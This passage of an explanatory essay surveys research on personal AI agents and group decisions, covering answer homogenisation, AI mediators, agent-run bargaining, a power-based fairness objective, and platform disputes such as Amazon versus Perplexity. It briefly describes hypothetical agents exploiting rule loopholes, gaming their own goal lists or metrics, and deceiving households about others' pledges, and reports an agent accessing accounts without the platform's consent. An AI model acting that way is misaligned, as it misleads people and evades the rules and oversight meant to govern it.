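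Researchers found the same pattern in other kinds of writing. According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), Anderson, Shah and Kreminski found that people's ideas were more alike when they used ChatGPT than when they didn't. In three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev, essays by people added about two to eight times as much to the overall variety as essays by GPT-4.

People who use different companies' models may still get similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how closely pairs of answers matched, with 1 for a perfect match. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8.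 Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help, two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave exactly the same one.

These scores are evidence of some convergence, but less than the original comparison suggested. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are close to 0.1 because such answers share no topic. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared them with scores for answers to the *same* request that express different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. Pairs of such answers typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study were about two to three times as likely to exceed 0.8.

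Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5 per cent of the metaphors mentioned a river. People have made the same comparison since Heraclitus, so the result doesn't necessarily show a lack of imagination. Neither study reports how often people would make it today. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that language models had written most of the "human" answers.

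*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) compares answers produced with AI to those of people working alone. The researchers collected 50 answers to each of eight creative tasks in each of four arrangements: people worked alone, people edited the AI's draft, people wrote a draft for the AI to finish, or the AI answered alone, to represent users who simply copy its answers. One task asked why the stars might be disappearing one by one. People working alone suggested a passing cloud, aliens draining the stars' energy, and an artist erasing an illusion. The example answers from the AI were all about dark matter or something like it.

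Variety generally fell as more people used the AI, and it fell fastest when they copied its answers. It fell less when people and the AI both contributed, but remained below the level of people working without AI. Average quality generally rose. If some of the people working "alone" secretly used AI, as Schaeffer and colleagues suspected in their pilot, the true loss of variety would be larger than measured. All the AI answers came from one model, so the results describe the worst case, in which everybody uses the same provider.

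Nguyen and colleagues give a formula for how variety depends on the share x of people who use the AI:

D(x) = (1 − x)² D₀ + x² D₁ + 2x(1 − x) D₀₁.

In its simplest form, D is the chance that two people picked at random choose differently. D₀ is that chance for two people without the AI, D₁ for two people with it, and D₀₁ for one of each. Suppose that people without agents divide evenly among four restaurants, while agents send all their users to the same one.

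| Share with an agent | Agents choose one of the four | Agents choose a fifth restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 75% |
| 20% | 72% | 80% |
| 50% | 56% | 69% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the variety disappears after half the people have agents. If the agents choose a restaurant that nobody else would have found, variety rises at first. So a study done when few people have agents could find that agents make choices more varied, but that finding would be a poor guide to what happens once everyone has one.

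This may help explain some encouraging results. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) compared stories from networks of people, AI models, or both. Variety declined over time in the AI-only network, while the mixed network started with less variety but ended with the most. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), people playing a search game made more unique guesses when their group included AI players.

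Providers could also build variety into their agents. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment with 300 plots from ten different AI characters, and suggests that giving everyone the same AI in the same way may have caused the similarity. Nguyen and colleagues found that combining a mixture of models or characters with more back-and-forth between the user and the AI preserved more variety. Rewording a request can also help. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling images, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent, although the number of different ideas didn't clearly rise.

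Similar advice can make a group's decisions worse even if it improves every member's judgement. Suppose that 101 residents vote on which of two heating systems will be cheaper to run, and each of them, judging independently, has a 60 per cent chance of being right. By the mathematics of Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, because the mistakes tend to cancel out. Now suppose that everyone follows an agent built on the same model, which is right 70 per cent of the time. Each resident is right more often than before, but they are all right or wrong together, so the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time.

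Real residents read the same newspapers and talk to each other, so their mistakes were never fully independent, and they would lose less by using agents than this suggests. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) summarises research on algorithmic monoculture, in which reliance on one model leads to correlated decisions and errors. But experiments on metaphors about time are limited evidence about votes or purchases. The models in these experiments also mostly received the same request, with no information about the person asking. Personal agents would have such information, for example that one user has a baby and another works nights. That should make their advice more varied, particularly on questions where people's circumstances differ, though those circumstances matter much less to whether a heating system will break down.

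### AI mediators

An AI can also help people find a view they share. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to mediate between people who disagreed about political and social questions. Each member of a small group first wrote an opinion. The model drafted statements that the group might endorse, the members criticised a draft, and the model revised it. Across experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer and less biased. Members' views often moved closer together, and the most successful statements included points from the minority while respecting the majority's position.

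A mediator like this would be very useful to a residents' association that can't get through an agenda in two hours. But the participants had no budget to divide and nobody had to live with the result, so it was easier for them to agree than it would be for neighbours in a dispute. It is also hard to tell from agreement alone whether people understood each other better or just accepted a well-written paragraph. And if a thousand councils used the same mediator, its phrasing and emphasis would influence all of them.

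A personal agent works for one member of a group, unlike Tessler's mediator, which works for the whole group. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes a trial that is closer to the personal case. Attendees' agents share a digital plaza, where they look for people with common interests, propose dinners and negotiate community decisions. This is a harder test of agreement because no participant is responsible for being fair to everyone.

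### Bargains among neighbours

The strongest case that agents help groups govern themselves draws on the economist Ronald Coase's work on bargaining. If an activity benefits one person more than it harms others, both sides can gain from a deal in which that person pays the others to accept it. Such deals are rare because finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them often costs more than the deal is worth. Seb Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that societies therefore rely on blunt rules such as bans, and that agents could make many of those rules unnecessary.

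Suppose a café may not use its terrace after ten in the evening. Keeping it open until midnight would be worth $900 a month to the owner. Ten households live close enough to hear the noise. Eight would put up with it for $30 a month each, and two, whose bedrooms face the terrace, would want $180 each. The total is $600, so a deal would gain $300. But if each negotiation takes $40 worth of people's time, all ten will cost $400 and the owner won't bother. If agents can handle each negotiation for $1, a deal would leave the café and its neighbours $290 better off in total.

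Krier expects agents to bring people together as well as bargain for them. In one of his examples, the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for accepting a factory's pollution. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, similarly imagines agents that cheaply mobilise people, negotiate for them and verify what was agreed. The households that wanted to save their pharmacy needed this sort of help.

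Shahidi and colleagues explain why reducing the effort of gathering information matters as much as reducing the effort of negotiating. Economists have long known good ways to match people with places, such as the deferred acceptance algorithm, in which one side proposes, the other side provisionally keeps the best offers, and those rejected propose again. Those who propose can't gain by lying about their preferences. But the method requires each person to rank every option, and hardly anyone would rank a thousand jobs. An agent could produce that ranking from a paragraph about what its user wants, so a town could use such methods to assign nursery places or allotments that it now gives to whoever asks first.

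The café's neighbours, however, can gain by lying. If the owner pays each household what it claims to need, one of the eight can claim $300 instead of $30. The total rises to $870, the deal still goes ahead, and that household makes an extra $270. If a second household does the same, the total rises to $1,140 and the deal fails. Agents that each bargain for a single user would quickly find this trick.

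Krier's solution is a bargaining club. Each household privately enters its minimum, the software makes the developer or café owner a single offer, and every member gets the same price, so members supposedly gain nothing by exaggerating. But satisfying the two households with bedrooms facing the terrace would take $180 for every household, or $1,800 in total, and the owner would refuse. Those two can also still push up the common price by exaggerating. If the owner instead paid each household $90, eight would be happy and two would lose $90 a month, so somebody would have to decide whether the eight may overrule the two.

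He also suggests charging people a percentage of whatever price they name. At 10 per cent, the man who falsely claims $300 a month would pay $30 a month, but each household that honestly names $180 would also pay $18.

Before any bargaining, the town has to decide who starts with the right. In the example, the neighbours had a right to quiet and the café had to buy it from them. If the café had the right to stay open, the neighbours would have to offer at least $900 for quiet that is worth $600 to them, so they wouldn't buy it. The terrace would be open until midnight either way, but in the second case the neighbours wouldn't be paid. Krier accepts that this choice belongs to democratic politics and that poor people may sell a right cheaply because they need the money. He also wants votes of equal weight, not payments, to settle questions such as a neighbourhood's character. The town would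 therefore also have to decide which questions can be settled by payment, and it couldn't do that by bargaining, because bargaining would already treat the question as one that payment can settle.

Members of a group also need to be able to contest what it decides. Krier imagines rules on noise and parking that adjust continuously as agents report their users' wishes, so that governing becomes more like setting a thermostat than passing laws. A resident who dislikes a by-law can read it, find out who voted for it and campaign against it. But if the price of late-night noise changes every few minutes because of ten thousand agents' bids, no one person chose it. Krier wants some of the process to be public, and proposes auditable offers and stable basic rights. This would show residents what happened, but they would still need somewhere to object and someone with the power to change the rules.

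Easier organising can also make it harder to tell what people want, just as a landlord learns less about who really wants a flat when applying takes no effort. If agents write the letters about a street closure, a council that used to receive 300 might receive 9,000 and learn very little from them. Shahidi and colleagues expect online services to respond by charging for posts or checking identities, which would also stop one person from posing as fifty. But charging for letters would mostly silence people without money, so a council would probably do better to survey a random sample of residents.

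### Carrying out what the group decided

Suppose a town votes during a drought to let people water their gardens only on alternate days. Until now, it has relied on people remembering such rules and being embarrassed to be seen breaking them. Agents that control sprinklers could follow the rule perfectly, which would save more water. They could also exploit the fact that the rule mentions "gardens" and not "vegetable beds", and have a user plant a few lettuces along the edge of the lawn as an excuse to water it every day. Agents could therefore make the town's decision much more effective or almost useless, depending on whether they comply with the rule or look for ways around it.

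Krier expects agents to cut enforcement costs, among others. The café owner could deposit her payment in advance, and software could release it each month if a noise meter stayed below the agreed level. Having people do these checks would be too expensive for a $30 deal. Someone would still have to decide what happens if the meter breaks or the owner disputes a reading, and Krier says that courts must back these contracts.

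Krier takes a harder problem from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argued that Coase's reasoning doesn't carry over to bargains with those who hold political power. A government can promise to keep a bargain, but no outside court can force it to, so people have less reason to trust the promise. Krier hopes that public records of agreements and automated audits would give those in power more reason to keep their promises. These tools would make broken promises easier to notice, but that helps only if citizens can respond, for example by voting the government out.

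### Companies have agents too

Another objection is that companies and governments would gain more from this technology than individuals would. It comes from a debate about *gradual disempowerment*, the idea that people could lose influence over society step by step as AI takes over the work and decisions that now make institutions depend on them. For example, a state funded mostly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to people whose work it no longer needed.

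Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*, imagines that everybody has an AI loyal to them. He points out that companies and states will have AI too, and can pay for more of it. People can already lose to a company with better lawyers, but he thinks AI will widen the gap. Today both sides think with human brains, so one clever person can sometimes outwit a large company. An individual with a cheap model probably couldn't outwit a company running the best one at full power. He adds that this isn't certain, and that researchers need to study how AI systems of unequal ability bargain.

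The bargaining experiments described earlier partly support him, since stronger models often got better terms, though not always. To address inequality, Krier proposes that governments or charities fund basic agents for people who can't afford them, much as states provide public defenders. This would give everyone an agent, but a company could still spend more on its own.

Kulveit's second argument, about coordination, would apply even if every agent were equally good. A company can design its agents to share information and pursue a single strategy, while individuals' agents serve people who want different things. The company's system would resemble the single coordinator in the experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, and a town of personal agents would resemble the less successful teams.

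Suppose that expanding the factory in Krier's example is worth $3 million to its owner, but the pollution would cost each of 10,000 residents $200, or $2 million in total. If the residents bargained together, they could demand between $2 million and $3 million. But suppose the owner needs only a majority to consent, and offers $20 to each resident who agrees, payable if more than half do. One resident's consent almost never decides whether the factory expands, so an agent that considers only its own user will accept the $20. If 5,001 agents accept, the owner gets permission for about $100,000, and every resident bears the $200 cost of the pollution.

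This is the same problem as the pharmacy's, except that here somebody profits from creating it. Loyal agents could complete the deal before anybody had heard of it. Without agents, a factory could still try the same thing, but it would have to approach thousands of people one by one, which would give them time to talk to each other.

A commenter on *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment* replies that individuals' agents can also coordinate, and far better than human negotiators can, as long as the people they serve share certain values. The residents here share one, since they would all rather have clean air than $20. Their agents could refuse to deal separately and bargain as one, if each could rely on the others to do the same. Simple rules can help agents coordinate, as Paliskara and colleagues found when they made agents read their messages before checking out.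 But that rule solved a problem of attention among people with compatible wishes, and it wouldn't have stopped anyone from taking the factory's money.

Another commenter proposes that the government give each citizen an equally powerful agent and have the agents debate in something like a giant parliament. Kulveit also concludes that people need a state whose institutions protect and increase their agency, although he would still rather they had representatives than not. Krier wants a smaller state but still relies on it for property rights, courts and limits on what agents may do. None of them thinks that loyal agents are enough by themselves. In the factory's case, the residents would need to adopt a rule before the offer arrived that their agents may sell consent only as a group.

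## Giving agents objectives that count other people

A rule that agents may sell consent only as a group would protect a town from one kind of offer. But someone has to think of each such rule in advance, and people will give agents tasks that no rule anticipated. Some researchers would therefore rather change an agent's objective so that it weighs effects on bystanders even when no rule mentions them.

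### Whether an agent should be loyal only to its user

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) gave an early statement of this position. It describes alignment as a four-way relation among the assistant, its user, its developer and society. Because these parties have competing claims, an assistant can go wrong by favouring any one of them too much. On this account, an assistant is misaligned if it serves its user perfectly but makes life worse for everyone around her, or if it steers her towards whatever earns its developer the most.

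However, "society" is a rather imprecise category for bystanders. The manager's colleagues are only a small part of society, and an agent could badly harm one of them even if society as a whole gained.

The opposing view is that an agent should do whatever it lawfully can for its user, as a lawyer does for a client. A lawyer who softened her case because the other side seemed nice would be doing her job badly, and her clients would stop confiding in her. On this view, legislatures should decide what people may do to one another, and software companies should not add their own limits. Impartiality can also be unfair. If a tenant's agent gave the landlord's interests equal weight while the landlord's agent pursued only the landlord's interests, the tenant would be at a disadvantage.

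Loyalty also protects users from providers. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies the duty that a trustee owes to someone who depends on him to companies whose users come to rely on an assistant that the company can keep changing. One danger is that the assistant advances the company's interests at the user's expense, which would be harder to detect if it were allowed to consider other people. If an agent doesn't haggle with a shop, its user can't easily tell whether it is taking the shop's interests into account or the shop has paid the agent's provider.

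The comparison with lawyers doesn't always hold, however. A client's opponent usually has a lawyer too, a judge hears both sides, and professional rules forbid some tactics that clients would like, such as misleading the court. Two people whose agents bargain over a lamp are in a roughly similar position if both agents are competent. But nobody represents the manager's colleagues when her agent takes the large room at midnight, and the case for pure loyalty is weakest when the other person doesn't know that anything is happening.

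### Counting the goals a person could attain

An agent can give weight to bystanders only if it has a measure of how it affects them. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham construct one in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Their agent uses a list of goals a person might have and a model of how she would behave if she pursued each one. It doesn't know, or try to learn, what anyone actually wants.

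The agent first estimates the chance, C, that she would attain a given goal if she tried. The estimate allows for her own mistakes and for what other people are likely to do, and it shrinks a little with every step of delay. The agent then combines the chances for all the goals on the list into her individual power, measured in bits:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ.

The exponent ζ (zeta) must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. A person who can attain any one of four goals she chooses, with certainty, has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Squaring the probabilities makes unreliable goals count for much less. If she had only a ½ chance of attaining whichever goal she chose, the four would add up to 4 × (½)² = 1, the same as one certain goal, and she would have log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

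A colleague who might want either meeting room, in the morning or the afternoon, has 2 bits if every request succeeds, the same as under empowerment. If the manager's agent then starts booking the large room all day and releases it in time for her on only half of the days, her total falls to 1 + 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 2.5, or about 1.3 bits. The loss would be larger if the list described her goals for the large room as "promise a client the large room a week ahead", which never succeeds, instead of "use the large room", which succeeds half the time.

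Because the measure accounts for mistakes, adding options doesn't always raise it. An agent that maximised empowerment in the older sense would offer its user as many restaurants as it could. Heitzig and Potham calculate that their agent would stop at roughly (r − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where r is how many times more likely the user is to pick the option she wants than any particular other one. If r is 20 and ζ is 2, the agent would offer 19 restaurants, and she would pick the right one only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent from a list of five. Many users would probably prefer the shorter list, and a higher ζ would make the agent offer fewer options.

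### Giving the most weight to people with the least power

The next step combines everyone's power into one figure:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over all the people affected and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the measure favours those with little power. Heitzig and Potham arrive at this formula by listing conditions that a fair total should meet and proving that only formulas of this kind meet them. It shouldn't matter which person has which amount of power, for example, and adding someone all-powerful to the population shouldn't change the total.

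Two of the conditions concern distribution. *Inequality aversion* requires the total to rise when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one, provided they don't swap places. *Limited trade-off* requires that some losses be so serious that no gain to an equally powerful person could make up for them. A plain sum of bits fails both, because moving a bit from one person to another leaves the sum unchanged and a large enough gain can outweigh any loss. Either condition, added to the more basic ones, is enough to produce the formula.

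The proof allows any ξ above zero. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the proposal, sets ξ to 1, which makes the formula easy to work out by hand. If a person can attain n goals with certainty, 2^(−I) is 1/n. The agent adds these fractions for everybody, and the smaller the sum, the higher P is.

Suppose that a user and a bystander can each attain four goals, and the user's agent is considering three actions.

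| | User's goals | Bystander's goals | Plain sum of bits | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Action A | 16 | 2 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Action B | 1,000 | 2 | 10.97 | 0.997 |
| Action C | 7 | 3 | 4.39 | 1.07 |

Action A gives the user 4 bits and leaves the bystander with 1. The plain sum rises from 4 to 5, but the fractions add up to 1/16 + 1/2 = 0.5625, so P falls from 1 to about 0.83. An agent that always chose the highest P would decline. It would also decline action B, because P limits how far the user's gains can offset the bystander's loss. The bystander's fraction of 1/2 is as large as the sum of both fractions was before, and no gain for the user can reduce it.

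The agent would, however, choose action C, which takes one of the bystander's four goals and gives the user three more. The formula therefore lets the agent take things from bystanders when the gain is large enough, rather than giving bystanders a right to keep what they have. The less they have left, the larger the gain must be.

### How much protection this gives

The agent that Heitzig and Potham propose doesn't always choose the highest P, because it considers long-term power and maximises "softly", choosing better actions more often without ruling out worse ones. If it had to choose between action A and doing nothing, and the effects were permanent, it would still take action A about 35 per cent of the time with the softness used in the 2025 paper. To reduce this to 1 per cent, a designer would have to raise the setting that controls softness seven- or eightfold.

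The softness is defensible because any measure of power will miss something important, and an agent that maximises a flawed measure may destroy whatever the measure leaves out. But that explanation is of little use to a bystander among the 35 per cent.

The choice of ξ matters just as much. Heitzig and Potham chose 1 because it protects a person's last choice between two goals. No gain to one other person who starts with at least as much power can justify taking that choice away, although gains to two other people can. If three people have two goals each, the fractions add up to 1.5. If one of them then drops to a single goal while the others rise to five each, the sum falls to 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4, and P goes up.

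The 2026 paper gives a condition that covers larger groups. If the loss of one person's last choice is to outweigh any gains to k others who start with the same power, 2^ξ − 1 must be at least k. For an office of forty people, ξ has to be about 5.3, and for a town of 6,000 about 12.6. Even at 5.3, a person with two goals adds forty times as much to the sum as a person with four. The agent would then give almost all its attention to whoever had the least power, and its user might get little of it. So somebody has to decide how many people's gains can justify one person's loss, which the mathematics doesn't settle.

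### Power as a limit on what the agent does for its user

An agent that maximised P wouldn't really be a personal agent, because its user would count only as one of the people affected, as under joint empowerment. An appendix to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* describes an arrangement that suits a personal agent much better. The agent learns what its user wants and helps her get it, but may take only actions that keep expected long-term human power at least as high as it would be if the present level lasted. Under this rule, it couldn't take action A.

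This would settle part of the dispute about loyalty, since the agent could freely take its user's side within the limit. It would also help weaker parties. For example, a tenant's agent could bargain hard against a large landlord, because the total barely changes when someone with a lot of power loses some of it.

Comparing actions with the present level works poorly when that level is already changing. If other agents are steadily reducing what bystanders can do, every option, including doing nothing, may leave the total lower than it is today, so the agent has no permissible action. If bystanders' options are growing, the limit is too loose. For example, when the office is about to open a third meeting room, the manager's agent could take most of the benefit for her without leaving the total lower than it is today.

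The limit applies to a total over individuals, so it could also miss harm to a group. If a town lost control of its hall, the total would reflect the loss only through what each resident could still attain. Heitzig and Potham mention measuring a group's power instead by the goals its members could attain together. This would come closer to capturing the autonomy of a group agent, but the AI agent would also have to decide which groups to count.

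### What the agent would have to know

Like joint empowerment, every version of the proposal requires the agent to model the people it affects, including strangers who want the same restaurant table. Collecting facts about each of them could invade the privacy of the people the agent is meant to protect. Heitzig and Potham reduce the need for this by using goals that people in general might have, which requires statistics instead of personal records. But such an agent would treat two bystanders alike even if only one of them could easily come on another day.

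Whoever writes the list of goals also strongly influences the result. Suppose a person can eat at any of four restaurants, which gives her 2 bits. If the list also distinguishes four dinner times at each restaurant, she has sixteen goals and 4 bits, although nothing in her life has changed. Because the formula gives less weight to people with more power, she now gets less protection than someone whose goals are listed in less detail. An agent that could influence the list could therefore get around the limit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an agent that maximises goal attainment can game the choice of goals. They don't consider this measure, or the others they compare it with, a safe objective by itself.

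One way to take the choice away from everyone would be to count each possible state of the world as a goal. Heitzig and Potham discuss this option, but it seems to bring back the problem of the worthless switches, since every combination of switch settings is a different state.

An agent can also increase people's power in ways they would object to. Heitzig and Potham expect their agent to mostly follow social norms, because people can attain more when everybody behaves as others expect. That would help with unwritten customs such as the one about the office's best room. But they also expect that it might deceive people about one another when false beliefs would help them attain their goals. For example, an agent could falsely tell each household that values the town's pharmacy that enough others had already promised to keep using it. They would all sign, which would make the claim true and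 keep the pharmacy open, but they would have agreed because of a lie. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for such false beliefs.

### When several considerate agents act at once

The formula describes one agent acting among many people. If everyone has an agent that follows it, the agents can still together cause harm that each would avoid if it acted alone.

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla can each attain four goals, so the fractions add up to 0.75. Ana's agent finds an action that would let her attain seven goals but leave Carla with one fewer. If only Ana's agent acts, the sum falls to 1/7 + 1/4 + 1/3, or about 0.73, which is an improvement. Ben's agent finds a similar action that would take a different goal from Carla, which would also be an improvement if only Ben's agent acted. If both act, Carla is left with two goals and the sum rises to 1/7 + 1/7 + 1/2, or about 0.79, so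 everyone's combined power is lower than at the start.

Each agent would hold back if it knew what the other had done, so in this case they only need to exchange messages or take turns. But Paliskara and colleagues found that agents don't reliably read their messages before they act. Agents from different providers might also use different lists of goals or different values of ξ, so they could disagree about whether Carla had lost anything significant.

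Users may not want an agent that counts other people. In the grid experiments by Yang and colleagues, users did worse when the assistant also counted the bystander, and surveys about self-driving cars suggest that people mainly want others to use impartial machines. With such an agent, the user in the table would give up twelve extra goals to spare a stranger the loss of two, but she could keep those twelve by using a rival's agent.

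### What experiments have tested

The only experiment on this objective so far appears to be a small one in the 2025 paper. It places a robot and one simulated person on a grid, with a locked door between her and the square she wants to reach. The robot isn't told which square that is, so it treats every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of her way. The last step is encouraging because assistants in Yang and colleagues' experiments often left a passage blocked.

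But there was no bystander, so the part of the formula that divides power between people had no effect. Heitzig and Potham have promised a companion paper on estimating power at larger scale and testing the approach, but it doesn't seem to have appeared as of November 2026. Their other predictions come from small mathematical models or, as with social norms and deception, from informal argument.

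A company could use a related measure without making it an agent's objective. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how to estimate, from records of interactions, how much more often people achieve their goals than they would by chance. They intend the measure for monitoring and advise against training on it, since a system rewarded for its score will learn to distort it. The measure would work less well for bystanders, because a diner who gives up before reaching the booking page leaves no record of what she was trying to do.

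### Fixed limits on what agents may do

A simpler way to protect bystanders is to give every agent a few specific limits. An agent might be allowed to hold only one restaurant table for a given evening, or be required to release a meeting room two days ahead unless its user confirms the booking. The agent can follow these limits without modeling anyone, and a bystander can tell when it has broken one. The limits also protect each person separately, so benefits to many users can't outweigh harm to one bystander.

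Fixed limits are cruder than a measure of power. A ban on second reservations would stop an agent from holding a spare table in an empty restaurant, where it does no harm, but would still let a thousand agents hold one table each. A measure of power could in principle distinguish these cases and also cover actions that nobody had thought to ban.

For the agents people can use now, the limits look more practical. Heitzig and Potham's agent plans with a detailed model of the world and of human behaviour, and they leave the hard problem of training such a model to others. Current agents rely on language models that follow written instructions. In the cheating experiments by Köbis and colleagues, an explicit ban worked better than a general reminder to be fair. Providers could ban the harms they already know about and use estimates of power to look for ones they have missed.

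### Rules that everyone affected could accept

Contractualism offers another way to choose such limits. This moral view holds that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that the people affected could reasonably agree to. Gabriel and colleagues lean toward it in saying that assistants should follow principles suited to their field of activity, and that these principles are best understood as the outcome of fair deliberation in society.

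Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues developed the idea in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue against aligning an AI system with anyone's preferences, whether the user's, the developer's or humanity's. Instead, they propose holding it to standards that suit its social role, such as assistant, and having everyone with a stake in that role negotiate those standards.

This gives a better account of loyalty than the power formula does. Most people are sometimes users and sometimes bystanders, so they could all accept that an agent may favour its user up to a point. The forty people in the office might agree that anyone can book the large room two weeks ahead for a visitor, but that bookings made "just in case" lapse after three days. The manager's agent could then pursue her interests without weighing them each time against those of the other thirty-nine people. A rule like this also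 takes account of why someone wants the room, which a count of attainable goals leaves out.

But people can't negotiate a standard for every situation. Sydney Levine and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AI systems should approximate the agreements that rational parties would reach, using quick rules of thumb when those are good enough and thinking harder when they aren't. An agent booking a room might just follow the office custom. Before cancelling another patient's clinic appointment, it would have to consider what both patients could accept, or ask them.

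A hypothetical agreement does not bind people in the way that an actual one does. An agent working for one side may be too ready to conclude that the other side would have agreed. The owner of the flat across the road might accept a limit on noise but not on tourists, while her neighbour's agent assumes that any reasonable person would accept both. The agent could also get an absent person's view wrong because its training material contains few people like her. Asking her would be more reliable, but it would take up her time. If forty agents each asked the hairdresser what she could accept, she would be on the phone all morning.

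## Who decides where personal agents may act

Rules that everyone could accept only protect people if someone makes agents follow them. At present, two kinds of company can do that. The provider that builds an agent decides what it will do for any user. The platform where the agent acts, such as a shop, a bank or a booking site, decides whether to let it in and on what terms.

An agent's provider and the site where it acts can each change many people's options at once. Suppose a provider's agents hold spare restaurant tables until eight in the evening by default, and the provider changes that time to noon. Restaurants all over town then have tables free for people who have never heard of the provider. The provider could reverse the change a month later, and those people would have no say in either decision. A booking site could do as much good by limiting each diner to one table an evening,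 but it could also admit only its own agent, which would mainly protect its business.

### Platform agents and agent advocates

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) classifies agents by whom they serve. A *platform agent* belongs to a company that stands, or hopes to stand, between people and what they want, as Amazon does in shopping. It serves that company's interests. An *agent advocate* acts only for its user. It might run on the user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud, where the user could see what it did and control what it recorded.

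The classification sorts intermediaries by whether they represent one side or go between both, whose interests they advance, and how much they determine what the two sides can do. A lawyer represents one side, while eBay goes between buyers and sellers, takes a cut, and stops them from exchanging contact details to deal directly.

Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to win by default, because the big platforms already have the users and the data, and need a return on the billions they have invested in AI models. Shoppers can still compare sites themselves, at some inconvenience. If a platform's agent does all the comparing, they have fewer chances to notice that it favours the platform's own products or those of its advertisers. The platform could also train its agent to refuse requests that break the platform's rules, whether or not those rules are legitimate. Kapoor and colleagues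 based these predictions on how platforms have behaved, and made them before Muse went on sale.

Muse is hard to classify because it acts for a shopper on Amazon's site against Amazon's wishes, as an advocate would, but Meta controls it. Meta is one of the companies whose power Kapoor and colleagues want to limit.

The distinction also does little to help bystanders. The agent that took the office's large room every day was a faithful advocate for the manager. Her colleagues might have done better with an agent that belonged to the calendar's owner, who has some reason to keep all forty people satisfied.

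### Depending on a provider that behaves well

Suppose a woman's agent has served her well for five years. It keeps track of which bills she disputes and which friends she sees on Sundays. Its provider could move it to a cheaper model tomorrow or stop it from dealing with a rival's shop. If domination means being exposed to a power one doesn't control, then whether the provider dominates her depends on what she could do about such decisions, not on how well the agent has served her.

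Being able to leave gives a user real control over her agent's provider if leaving is easy. Kapoor and colleagues expect it to be harder than giving up a website, because a new agent would lack everything the old one had learned about her. If she had to start again from nothing, the provider could let the service get quite a lot worse before she left, whereas it would have to treat her carefully if she could transfer those records to a competitor in an afternoon. Even if the provider behaved the same way in both cases, on Pettit's account she would be less free when she couldn't transfer her records.

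In many countries a regulator limits what a water company may charge and when it may cut someone off, which is the sort of control Pettit asks for. People also depend on water companies, yet few feel dominated by them. A critic who thinks that unused power takes away no freedom would still disagree with Pettit, but could accept that the risk grows with the three things Kapoor and colleagues single out: how few people control the agents, how consequential the agents' tasks are, and how many parts of life they cover.

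Bystanders are in a worse position than users because they can't leave a provider they never joined. Competition may even hurt bystanders, since providers attract users by getting them more tables, not by releasing tables sooner. It would be odd to say that a provider with a few thousand users dominates bystanders, but if three companies ran nearly everyone's agents and nobody outside could contest their settings, bystanders would have a stronger complaint of domination than users would.

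### Amazon, Perplexity and Muse

Platforms can limit providers' power by blocking their agents, and in 2026 several did. The longest dispute concerns Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet's agent can log into a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of secretly accessing customers' accounts and ignoring requests to stop. Perplexity said Amazon objected to agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

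In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a temporary ban on Perplexity's AI shopping agent. According to The Decoder's *Amazon gets court order blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, she found strong evidence that Perplexity had used password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. By that reasoning, a shopper's consent isn't enough to let an agent use their account.

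The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the ban on 4 August. It held that Comet's users were the ones who accessed Amazon, so Perplexity probably hadn't broken the federal law against computer hacking. The court wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

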